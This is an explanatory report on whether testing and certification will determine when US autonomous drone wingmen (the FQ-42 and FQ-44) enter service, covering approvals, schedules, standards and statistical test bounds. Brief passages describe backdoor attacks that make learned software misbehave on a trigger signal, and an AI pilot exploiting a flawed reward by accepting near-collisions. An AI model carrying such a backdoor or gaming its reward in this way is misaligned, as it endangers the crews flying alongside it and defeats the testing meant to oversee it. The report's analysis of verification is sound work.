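# Will verification requirements set the pace for autonomous combat aircraft?

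## What has to be verified before an autonomous combat aircraft is fielded

An autonomous combat aircraft is an uncrewed aircraft, built to carry weapons or support combat, whose software does most of the flying and makes some of the tactical decisions. The US Air Force is buying drone wingmen, which fly alongside crewed fighters, under the name Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Two jets fill the role so far, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. Many news reports still use their prototype names, YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. The Air Force wants these aircraft to strike, scout and jam with little direction from the pilots they accompany, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. It hopes eventually to own about 1,000, and puts the price of the first ones at roughly $30 million or less each, a third of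 the price of an F-35.

Before a squadron may use an autonomous combat aircraft, several offices have to agree that it flies safely, that its weapons are safe and lawful, and that it does its job. Verification is the work of convincing them. In the strict sense, it means showing by test, analysis or proof that a system meets its stated requirements, but the word is also used for all the work of showing that the system is fit for use. This work may take long enough to determine when the aircraft enter service, or the date may depend instead on factories, budgets, waivers and rivalry with other militaries.

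### Remote pilots, missiles and AI pilots

The crew of a remotely piloted drone such as the Reaper fly it from a ground station over a radio or satellite link. An autonomous combat aircraft takes higher-level orders. In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in the air for the first time, giving "high-level tactical directives" that the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). A fighter pilot could hardly steer a second aircraft by hand while flying their own.

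An autonomous combat aircraft can go wrong in far more situations than a missile can, and in many of them friendly people are nearby. Missiles also fly themselves, and many find their targets with their own sensors, but a missile flies once, usually for minutes, towards a target or an area that somebody chose before launch. The aircraft takes off from a base, shares the sky with friendly crews for hours, may carry missiles of its own, and has to return and land.

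The software has two parts. Flight autonomy handles take-off, navigation, stability and landing. Mission autonomy handles tactical tasks such as holding formation, searching, intercepting and evading. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, describes flight autonomy as the part tied closely to safety-critical code, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that experiments with the aircraft, calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat". When a person orders a take-off, the mission software passes the order to the flight software, which carries it out.

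The two parts connect through a standard government-owned interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. The aircraft makers are responsible for joining them on their own jets, as Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* explains. In February 2026, Helfrich disclosed that a YFQ-44A had switched in flight from Shield AI's mission software to Anduril's own.

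If the boundary between flight software and mission software holds, engineers can check the flight software thoroughly and leave it alone while vendors revise the mission software every few weeks. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) describes Air Force officials making this case at a symposium in early 2026. Their argument is sound but incomplete. A fault in the mission software should not make the jet stall, but it could still send a stable jet through another aircraft's airspace or after the wrong target, and checking the flight software would not prevent that.

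An AI pilot, a program that flies and fights the aircraft in place of a person, usually learns by reinforcement learning. The program takes in a description of the situation, such as its own speed and height and an opponent's position, and outputs a control action. At first its actions are close to random. As it flies in a simulator, a scoring rule gives it a reward *r*ₜ at each moment *t*, and the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, to raise the expected total Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. After a very large number of simulated flights it may fly extremely well, but nobody wrote the rules it follows, so nobody can check them line by line. It also learns whatever the score and the simulator reward. An AI pilot that gains points for hits and loses none for near-collisions will learn to accept near-collisions.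 Some mission software, such as that for formation flying and search patterns, can be conventional code, which is easier to inspect.

### The approvals

A US combat aircraft needs seven kinds of approval or review. The order below is approximate because several happen at the same time and some restart when the design changes. Some are required by statute, and others by policy that officials can waive.

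Airworthiness certification comes first, because Air Force policy forbids a first flight without approval. The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025) defines airworthiness as a design's ability "to safely attain, sustain, and complete flight" within approved limits. A Department of Defense rule requires every service to assess the airworthiness of its aircraft under its own policy. Engineers draw their criteria from the Department of Defense handbook *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, which covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and is guidance only. The head of Air Force Materiel Command holds the approval authority, and a senior engineer, the Technical Airworthiness Authority, exercises it with a staff that is supposed to be independent of the programme.

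The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Approvals* (2022) sets out two forms of approval: a Military Type Certificate for a design that substantially meets its agreed criteria, and a Military Flight Release, with restrictions and an expiry point, for one that does not yet meet them. Test flights are flown under a release. Programme managers "should" get the full certificate before operational test or first operational use, but the authority may issue a release for those as well. An aircraft can therefore reach a squadron while some airworthiness evidence is still outstanding. The 2025 policy also lets commanders fly missions, with prudent precautions, when timely approval is not feasible.

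How long this step takes depends partly on paperwork. The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024) includes a memorandum that cut the number of formal risk sign-offs. On major programmes, one senior official would accept the design's high risks once, before first flight. The Air Force Test Center would then run the test campaign while the airworthiness engineers continued their work in parallel. According to the memorandum, a related change for contractor-owned aircraft improved the time needed for software updates on the T-7A trainer by 77%. This is the service's own figure, given without a method, but it suggests that officials can sometimes shorten verification substantially without dropping any tests.

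The weapons also need safety checks. The Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board, with members from across the Air Force and Space Force, studies hazards such as accidental detonation of a warhead. The Air Force's Chief of Safety certifies new munitions on its advice. The Department of the Air Force's *Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board* (2025) includes flight vehicles intended to carry and fire munitions in the board's remit, so the board reviews a drone wingman as well as its missile. A separate process called SEEK EAGLE certifies that a given aircraft can safely load, carry and release a given weapon, according to Eglin Air Force Base's *Air Force SEEK EAGLE Office*. Even a missile used for decades on other fighters therefore needs clearance for a new jet's weapons bay. Urgent needs could also follow a faster route under a temporary memorandum of November 2025, which let the board's chair sign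 a statement of the known hazards. The programme then had 180 days to start pursuing full certification.

In developmental testing, engineers and test crews check whether the aircraft meets its specification, for example whether it reaches the required speed, holds its place in formation and releases the missile cleanly. The Air Force Test Center runs the tests with the contractors. The officials in charge of the programme use the results to decide whether to continue, and no single certificate is issued.

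In operational testing, ordinary military users try production-representative equipment under realistic conditions to establish whether a unit can do its job with it. The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center conducts these trials, and a Pentagon director of operational test oversees those of the larger programmes. This is probably the hardest approval for mission autonomy to win, because a drone might meet its whole specification and still be useless to a fighter pilot who cannot predict what it will do next.

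Jensen's Experimental Operations Unit already has drone wingmen and took them through an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in July 2026, which The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) covers. The exercise involved ordinary airmen in a realistic setting, but it was not an operational test. The unit's job is to find out how to use the aircraft and send corrections back to the vendors, and its exercises don't produce a pass-or-fail result.

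Military lawyers conduct a legal review of whether the law of war permits the weapon at all, for instance whether anyone could aim it at soldiers without hitting civilians indiscriminately. The munitions board's rules state that a safety analysis does not count as this review. If the aircraft could choose and attack targets with no further human decision, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, may also require a review by senior officials. An aircraft under human release, where a person decides on each use of a weapon, largely avoids that step.

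Finally, the aircraft needs cybersecurity authorisation. An official weighs the risk that an intruder could get into the aircraft, its control stations or its data links, and signs an authority to operate if the risk is acceptable.

Most of these procedures suit a design that doesn't change. Under the 2022 bulletin, an aircraft needs a new airworthiness approval if its approved configuration, intended use or accepted risks change. Cantwell reports that Jensen, by contrast, hopes to fly, criticise the software, send off the corrections and have a better version the next day. To allow this, approving officials would have to decide in advance which changes need a new review, and the separation of mission software from flight software is the main thing that might make that possible.

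### When verification sets the pace

Verification sets the pace if it is on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must finish before fielding. Finishing verification sooner would then bring fielding forward. A long list of approvals does not by itself put verification on that path.

In a hypothetical programme, the airframe is ready in month 24, the software passes verification in month 36, and the squadron completes its training in month 30. The three run in parallel and the unit needs all of them, so fielding comes in month 36, the latest of the three dates. The table shows how the fielding date changes when one of these dates moves.

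| Case | Airframe | Software | Squadron | Fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 24 | 36 | 30 | 36 |
| Airframe 10 months late | 34 | 36 | 30 | 36 |
| Software 4 months early | 24 | 32 | 30 | 32 |
| Software 10 months early | 24 | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| Simpler software first | 24 | 22 | 30 | 30 |

A ten-month delay at the factory would not change the fielding date. Saving four months on the software would bring fielding forward by four months, but saving ten would bring it forward by only six, because the squadron would then be the last to be ready. Even waiving verification entirely would gain no more than six months.

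In the last case, the Air Force accepts the aircraft with less capable software, which lets it, for example, hold formation and carry a sensor. That software passes verification in month 22. Training now sets the pace, and the aircraft enter service in month 30. The full software still arrives in month 36. Verification did not delay the first aircraft in the squadron, but it may have delayed the first one able to do the whole job. This is close to US policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Helfrich describes the starting point as a "minimum viable product" that vendors will keep improving.

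A milestone such as "software verified in month 36" combines the time spent writing the software with the time spent checking it. Suppose the squadron is ready in month 30 and waits six months for the software. If the vendor finishes writing in month 28, the checks take eight months and account for the whole wait. If the vendor finishes in month 35, the checks take one month, and the wait is mainly due to the difficulty of writing the software. Programme announcements seldom separate writing time from checking time.

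The tasks also depend on each other. If the squadron needs four months with the verified software to complete its training, fielding slips to month 40, and each further month of verification delays it by another month. The Air Force is trying to reduce this dependence by putting the experimental unit next to the developmental testers, so that work on tactics and training can start before the software is final.

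### Contract, delivery, initial capability, combat

Fielding an aircraft means delivering it to operational units in a form they are allowed to use. News reports often treat different events as an aircraft's arrival, and most of these are not fielding.

The US Air Force announced production contracts for both jets on 17 June 2026, for at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September it was planning for at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick (2026), *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the June awards signify that the jets meet mission requirements and are ready for full-scale manufacturing. The same announcement schedules the choice of a main mission software supplier for summer 2027, so the Air Force ordered the airframes about a year before it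 expected to choose the main software that would fly their missions.

*First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the first aircraft from Anduril's Ohio factory came off the line in late July. Delivery, the handover to the customer, is a separate step. *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force took delivery of an FQ-42 at Creech in September. A delivered aircraft may go to testers or an experimental unit, and it can sit on a ramp for a long time before a combat squadron is allowed to use it in war.

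Initial operational capability is the closest of these milestones to fielding. A service declares it when a first unit has enough aircraft, trained people, spare parts and support to carry out a defined set of missions. The service also sets the criteria, and can make them modest. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the winning mission software for the drone wingman has to meet the criteria by summer 2027. That deadline applies to the software, but the squadron also needs maintenance, facilities, doctrine and people.

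Combat use is a separate milestone, and it can come before the others. The Air Force sent two development models of its E-8 radar aircraft to the Gulf War in 1991, years before it declared the type operational. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that the General Atomics jet had fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay over the Mojave Desert, but this was a test against a digital target.

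## Four views of what will set the pace

Most public statements about what could delay autonomous combat aircraft come from people explaining a programme or pressing for a policy, and few are outright forecasts. They support four positions: that testing will determine when the aircraft enter service, that rivalry will override testing requirements, that something other than testing will take longer, and that testing will limit what the aircraft may do without delaying their entry into service. Some of these people would accept parts of more than one position.

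### Testing will set the date

The case that verification will set the pace rests on three premises. Existing test methods cannot show that learned software is fit for combat. Better methods will take longer to develop than the jets. Commanders will not use software they don't trust, and they won't trust it without evidence that it is fit for combat. If all three hold, the aircraft would have to wait for better test methods even if the airframes, money and crews were ready.

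The best support for the premise about existing methods is the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which the Air Force requested. The committee concluded that without significant improvements in testing, the Air Force "will be unable to successfully incorporate AI" into its systems. Testers can predict the responses of learned software only statistically, and its behaviour may change as it takes in new data, so the committee thought it unclear what requirements they should test against. An enemy could also corrupt the software so that it misbehaves when it later receives a particular signal, which is called a backdoor attack, and the best available tests may find nothing until the signal appears.

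Not all of this applies to a drone wingman. A vendor can freeze a trained AI pilot before testing so that it doesn't change in service, although testers then have to examine a new version after each update. The committee was also describing an Air Force whose AI work mostly concerned image recognition and language processing. It found no formal Pentagon-wide guidance on testing AI, but the Pentagon has since issued some. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testers, lists emergent behaviour and "calibrated trust" among what they need to test early to avoid costly rework. Calibrated trust means that users rely on a system about as much as it deserves. The committee also found a lack of expert staff and test infrastructure, which a guidebook doesn't supply.

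The premise about trust goes back at least to 2020, when Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, and her co-authors Chefitz and Haines argued in *Building Trust Through Testing* that a robust test system would increase trust in military AI and so speed up its deployment. On this argument, weak testing causes the delay. *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, an account of the paper's launch event by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, records doubts about how easily testing could be improved. Ashley Llorens of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory said that autonomous systems can be hard to test safely even on a test range. Avril Haines asked whether the Pentagon could meet high standards without stifling innovation.

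Serving officers also worry about trust. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026) is the transcript of a February panel with Helfrich, Jensen and Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center. Epperson said he had to be able to trust the drones to do what he asked. Jensen said every crew in a strike package of 150 aircraft needs to know that the drones will stay in their assigned block of airspace. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, wants human pilots to be able to understand the software's decisions. Outside the service, the Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots* (2025) lists human trust among the remaining limits, along with technical faults such as slow responses.

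But commanders may be willing to use the aircraft well before testing is finished. Helfrich told the panel that pilots trying out the control interface at first wanted all the information and control over every detail. After watching the software do a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave it broader orders. If commanders come to trust the software in the same way, that would weaken the case for testing as the slow step. It would also be a little worrying, because several hundred good simulator runs are poor evidence about rare failures.

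The Navy's MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker, shows how missing evidence can complicate a production decision. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, judged that the Navy had too little data for the decision it had planned for the summer of 2025. The Navy then planned to make the decision in fiscal year 2026. The data were lacking because the Navy had not completed an adequate assessment with a production-representative aircraft or ground station. Building that equipment, rather than testing it, may have been the slow step.

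### Rivalry will push the tests aside

Verification takes only as long as officials allow, and they can waive many of the approvals. If they come to believe that a rival is about to field comparable aircraft, having no drones may look more dangerous to them than having poorly tested ones. On this view, they will then shorten, postpone or waive any requirements that would delay the aircraft, which will enter service before the testers are satisfied.

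Some officials would welcome a version of this. Colonel Alec Spencer directs SEEK EAGLE, the weapons-clearance office. According to Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* (2026), he has tried to stop his engineers from seeking a 99.9% solution on every clearance, and to have them accept an 80% solution when the need is urgent. The engineers describe the remaining risk, and Spencer accepts it on behalf of the Air Force. On the same panel, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command said that rivals were building more aircraft and more weapons. He contrasted the 15 to 20 years from design to initial fielding of a traditional aircraft with the drone wingman's progress from design to initial production in under three. (Production comes before fielding, so the real gap is smaller than those numbers suggest.)

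Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make the argument from rivalry in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," they write, because Russia is fielding autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. Their account of Russia is not quite consistent, since they write that it already fields fully autonomous systems, but also that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, although Russia's V2U has come closest. Either way, the V2U is a small attack drone, which needs much less verification than a jet that flies among friendly crews.

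Neither Spencer nor the CSIS paper proposes abolishing testing. Spencer's 80% applies to weapons clearances, not to the AI pilot. Bondar and Mande call for systematic evaluation around the software and for the military to start experimenting now on its own training ranges. Their advice could speed up verification, because exercises produce evidence. It supports the premise that rivals create pressure for speed, but not the conclusion that officials will abandon the tests.

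Others expect the same pressure and fear it. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned the defence secretary that compressing tests and cutting back reviews could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. He added that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded system into causing an accident, so that an allied government would stop letting US forces use its bases or airspace.

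NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports opposing opinions from people with different worries. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that any discussion of the policy had to include what adversaries were doing. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job was to update the directive in 2022, was less concerned about a new revision because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. His view makes some sense, since an air force gains little from a wingman that might shoot at its own side, however fast its rivals are moving.

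General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, also describes the testing so far as normal. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* quotes him as saying that the programme was following "the same detailed approach used in every other aircraft developmental test program". He was talking about flights with inert weapons, and an emergency could change the approach later. But neither Gallego nor the advocates of speed name a test that the drone wingman programme has skipped.

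### Something else will be slower

A drone with fully verified software still needs funding, a factory to build it, a crewed fighter that can exchange data with it, and a squadron that knows how to use it. If any of these takes longer than verification, verification will not determine when the drone enters service.

Major Trent McMullen, who leads a test division at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, gives first-hand evidence for the view that integration is the slow step. His team flies AI agents on two XQ-58 drones that stand in for the drone wingman. On a panel covered by Aerospace America, he said that creating the agents had not been the hardest part. The team had more trouble connecting them to older hardware and data links, and working with requirements that weren't written with autonomy in mind. But his remark doesn't settle how building or integrating the agents compares with proving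 that they are ready for squadron service.

Integration with crewed fighters has met at least one goal on schedule. In February, Helfrich said the Air Force had already tried the F-22's control equipment with a stand-in drone and would work on linking the fighter with the real aircraft during 2026. The October flight with an F-22 met that goal, as Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. Getting whole squadrons of fighters and drones to work together under jamming will be much harder.

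Funding could also delay the aircraft. The Air Force will order the first production lot once its 2027 budget is approved, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). A late or reduced budget would therefore delay that lot regardless of test results. The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to start buying, which would pay for about 33 aircraft at $30 million each if all of it went on the aircraft themselves. Helfrich says the actual price is lower, so the number could be higher.

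Air Force leaders have talked a lot about production. In March 2026 General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said that officials would set new production goals, which could exceed the 100 aircraft originally envisaged by 2029. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'* links this to Air Force Secretary Troy Meink's new emphasis on production. Helfrich said when he announced the contracts that the size of the orders would depend partly on how well the two firms deliver "capability at speed and scale".

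Anduril designed its Ohio factory to build up to 150 aircraft a year. One year at that rate would cover the minimum of 150 by the end of the decade, even without any aircraft from General Atomics. The later plan for 500 by 2032 would take more than three years at full rate. Production looks more likely to limit the size of the fleet than to delay the first squadron, if the new factory can get anywhere near its planned output.

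The squadrons may take longer to prepare than the jets. Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, stresses that successful flight tests don't amount to readiness. Jensen told the February panel that the Air Force was still working out who should serve in its "autonomous fighter squadrons". It might be able to use people from existing specialties, or it might have to train people for a new one.

The wider record also suggests that testing is only one of many causes of delay. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the Pentagon's major programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Of the 40 programmes that started between 2018 and 2025 on a separate fast-track route meant to take five years, 18 began with immature technologies. GAO does not assess the drone wingman individually. Immature technology is also hard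 to separate from testing as a cause of delay, because testing often reveals that a technology is immature.

### Testing will limit what the aircraft may do

Helfrich told the February panel that he bristles when people ask whether the mission software will be ready on day one. He thinks the question treats the first version as final, when the plan is to start with a minimum viable product.

On this view, some tasks are much easier to verify than others, and an aircraft that does only the easily verified ones is still of some use to a commander. Slow verification would therefore limit what the aircraft is permitted to do at first, but would not delay its arrival.

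Jensen compares the software to a student pilot. It must be able to stay in its airspace, fly and avoid other aircraft before it is given harder tasks, and the eventual aim is to match a highly proficient fighter pilot. The flight tests have followed roughly this order. Shield AI's software first flew the YFQ-44A in February 2026. By November it had flown several drones in formation and carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

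The contracts are also designed for software that will change. DefenseScoop reports that three suppliers have six months to get as close as they can to the standard for initial operational capability, and that one or two of them will then continue for another six. The Air Force can still order software from any of the six companies in its pool, and it plans a large competitive fly-off at the three-year point, when it may change suppliers.

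There are good reasons to doubt Helfrich's view. Even the basic tasks affect safety, since a drone that strays out of its airspace could kill a friendly crew. If the minimum acceptable standard is high, verifying even the simplest useful version may take long enough to delay the aircraft. Helfrich also has an obvious interest in presenting incomplete software as deliberate. GAO found that most of the weapon programmes it examined had yet to fully adopt the minimum-viable-product approach, so he has few precedents to cite.

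The claim is also hard to test because the Air Force is free to set modest criteria for initial capability. It could field aircraft that do very little and call that the first step, so almost any outcome would count as success. The claim is testable only if someone writes down beforehand which tasks the first squadron needs the aircraft to perform.

### Signs that would tell the views apart

The four positions lead to different expectations about the next few years.

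| Position | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing will set the date | Finished jets and software wait for approval, and officials blame missing test evidence for slipped dates | Testers finish their work while the squadron is still waiting for jets or crews |
| Rivalry will push the tests aside | Officials grant waivers, shorten trials or send aircraft to war before operational testing ends | Officials accept a delay to finish a trial although a rival is fielding similar aircraft |
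| Something else will be slower | Approved software waits for jets, budgets, data links or trained people | Jets and trained crews are ready and have no approved software |
| Testing will limit the tasks | Aircraft arrive on time with a short list of tasks, which grows as test evidence comes in | The date slips even after officials cut the list |

Several of these signs are easy to misread. A slipped date alone doesn't support any one view, because either a late budget or a failed test can cause it. When jets sit idle until their software is ready, the delay may come from writing the software rather than testing it. Officials may waive a test because they fear a rival or because the test was unnecessary.

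Restricted tasks are also ambiguous as evidence for the view that testing limits what the aircraft may do. McMullen's test teams make their AI agents ask permission before a simulated shot, following the principle of human control over lethal decisions. More test data alone would not lift such a restriction. Officials would have to say they were withholding permission for lack of evidence before the restriction supported that view.

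The Air Force's choice of mission software in summer 2027 should help show which view is right, since the winner is supposed to have met the criteria for initial capability by then. If no supplier has met them, the Air Force can delay the choice, lower the criteria or accept the software with exceptions. A delay would fit the view that the software or its testing sets the date, and lower criteria would fit the view that testing limits the aircraft's tasks. If it granted exceptions because of a threat from China, that would be evidence that rivalry can override the tests.

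### The questions in dispute

Behind the four positions are five disagreements about facts.

1. Can testers gather enough evidence about learned software in a reasonable time? Those who expect testing to set the date think not, at least with present methods. Simulators can supply enormous numbers of flights, but those flights help only as far as the simulator behaves like the real sky and a real enemy.

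2. Can limits on the software replace some of the evidence? A simple monitor might override the AI pilot before a collision, or a person might decide on each shot. The testers would then have less to prove about the AI pilot itself, although they would have to show that the monitor works and that the person has enough time and information to decide.

3. What has moved the dates so far? The production contracts came four months early, even though a crash in April 2026 stopped test flights of one of the two jets for about six weeks. Official explanations for such changes are useful evidence, but officials seldom publish the whole schedule, so outsiders can't easily see which step was on the critical path.

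4. Will the rules hold when they become inconvenient? Officials can rewrite a policy much more easily than a statute. They can also comply with a rule on paper by holding a trial that is too small to reveal much.

5. Do rivals force the issue? Officials often mention China and Russia when they argue for speed, but they might want the same speed for other reasons, such as cost or frustration with the purchasing system. Stronger evidence would be a test that officials dropped or shortened in response to a particular advance by a rival.

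## How much evidence a safety claim needs

The time testers need to gather enough evidence about learned software depends on what kind of evidence officials will accept and how rare they want failures to be. Engineers can show that they wrote a program carefully, or they can run it and count the failures. Civil aviation relies mainly on evidence of careful writing, which is a poor fit for trained neural networks. Counting failures works for any software, but it can take anywhere from a few weeks to many thousands of years.

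### How engineers certify conventional flight software

DO-178C is the standard that American and European regulators accept for software in civil aircraft. It doesn't bind the US Air Force, which makes its own airworthiness findings, but it is a useful benchmark for what an AI pilot lacks.

Engineers first work out what would happen if the software failed. The software is at level A if a failure could destroy the aircraft, and at level E if a failure would have no effect on safety. Higher levels need more thorough checks. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces the scale that links the levels to probabilities. A catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and a major one, which corresponds to level C, less than once in 100,000.

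The engineers then trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code, and the test results. Suppose that, away from a runway, the aircraft must start to climb if it drops below 150 metres. A reviewer can find the line of code that compares the height with 150 metres and the test at 149 metres. The reviewer can also start from the code and question any line that doesn't trace back to a requirement.

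Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. If no test reaches a branch of the code, either a test is missing or the branch has no purpose. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

A trained neural network has no line of code that compares the height with 150. It may command a climb at the right moment, but nobody can match any one of its learned numbers to a requirement. Structural coverage also stops being informative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

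A network is still testable. If the vendor freezes it after training, it can give the same output every time it receives the same input, so testers can repeat a failure and study it. Researchers also have tools that can prove a network behaves properly across a range of inputs, and they have applied some to the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. But Durand and colleagues describe these tools as slow and limited to small networks of particular designs.

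### The replacement that committees are drafting

The standards bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe have had a joint committee working on AI in aviation since 2019. Its main document, which will be numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, adds a process for learned components to the existing standards. DO-178C would still cover the conventional software around those components.

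The process follows a W shape described in a 2020 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, running down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The W adds a second V for learning. Engineers set requirements for the learned component, collect and check the data, train the network, and test it on data it hasn't seen. They then build the trained network into the aircraft's computer, check that it still behaves as it did in the laboratory, and test it with the rest of the system.

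In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 ballot comments and hoped to publish the document in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Even if the committee meets that date, the first issue will not cover a typical AI pilot. It applies only to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. The committee has left reinforcement learning, the usual way to train an AI pilot, for a second issue. EUROCAE aims to finish a study of what the standard lacks on reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027, but that study will not be a standard.

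Regulators have gone somewhat further in their own guidance. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, which adds coverage of reinforcement learning and of operations with no human user present. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such application, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its recommendation.

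So civil aviation has no finished standard that the Air Force could use for a reinforcement-learning program that flies a jet. The delay to ARP6983 doesn't directly hold up the drone wingman, because the Air Force can approve the aircraft without it. But Air Force engineers will have to make their own argument that the AI pilot is safe, and the officials who judge that argument will have few precedents.

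It is also uncertain how much a good process proves. The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises how developers build a network more than how well it performs once finished. Littlewood and Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, made a similar complaint about conventional software in a 1993 paper, and their *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) finds its basic message still valid. Regulators demanded extremely low failure rates, could not confirm that a program met them, and certified it on evidence of good practice instead. Good practice probably helps, but Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much.

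### The zero-failure bound

Testers can avoid relying on the process by flying the aircraft and counting losses. Suppose losses happen at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per flight hour. The probability of flying *T* hours without a loss is then e^(−*rT*). The testers want *T* to be long enough that an aircraft with a loss rate of *r* or worse would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

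e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *T* = −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

To show with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below *r*, they therefore need about 3/*r* hours without a loss. (This is not the same as a 95% probability that the aircraft is safe enough, which would also depend on what they had reason to believe before the test.)

The Air Force's first production contracts are for at least 150 aircraft. Assuming each flies 200 hours a year, the fleet would fly 30,000 hours a year. The table also shows ten test aircraft flying at the same rate.

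| Tolerated loss rate | Hours needed without a loss | Ten test aircraft | Fleet of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 18 months | 5 weeks |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 15 years | 1 year |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 150 years | 10 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 1.5 million years | 100,000 years |

The last row is the civil standard for catastrophic failures, and it is why regulators can't certify airliner software by test flights alone. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

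The paper's argument concerns ultrareliability, defined as fewer than one failure per ten million hours. It is much weaker when applied to an uncrewed aircraft. A loss rate of one per 100,000 hours falls in the paper's "moderate" band, and a fleet could demonstrate that rate within the aircraft's service life, though probably not before anyone wanted to use the aircraft.

The table is optimistic in one respect, because an aircraft that meets the requirement can easily fail the test. If the true loss rate is half the tolerated one, the chance of flying 3/*r* hours without a loss is e^(−1.5), or about 22%. To have a good chance of passing, the aircraft has to be several times better than the requirement. Testers could instead plan from the start to allow one loss, but they would then need about 4.7/*r* hours, or 470,000 hours for a tolerated rate of one loss per 100,000 hours.

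The same reasoning applies to weapons, except that testers count engagements instead of hours. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements is wrongful, such as an attack on a friendly aircraft, they need about 3,000 engagements without a wrongful one. A test range that staged ten suitable encounters every working day would take more than a year. If a person has to approve each shot, the trials need to include that person, because the claim is about the software and the person together.

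A simulator could run 3,000 engagements far more quickly. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but they point out that other doubts then matter more. Testers have to trust both the simulator and the method used to judge whether each result was correct. If the real radar sometimes confuses two aircraft flying close together but the simulated radar never does, testers won't find that mistake even in a million simulated engagements.

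### The tolerated loss rate is a policy choice

The difference between five weeks and ten years comes entirely from how many losses the Air Force will accept. Littlewood and Strigini thought officials could set looser requirements for some systems, at least early in their service. This would be a political decision about acceptable risk, and officials would not need to claim more than the technical evidence could prove.

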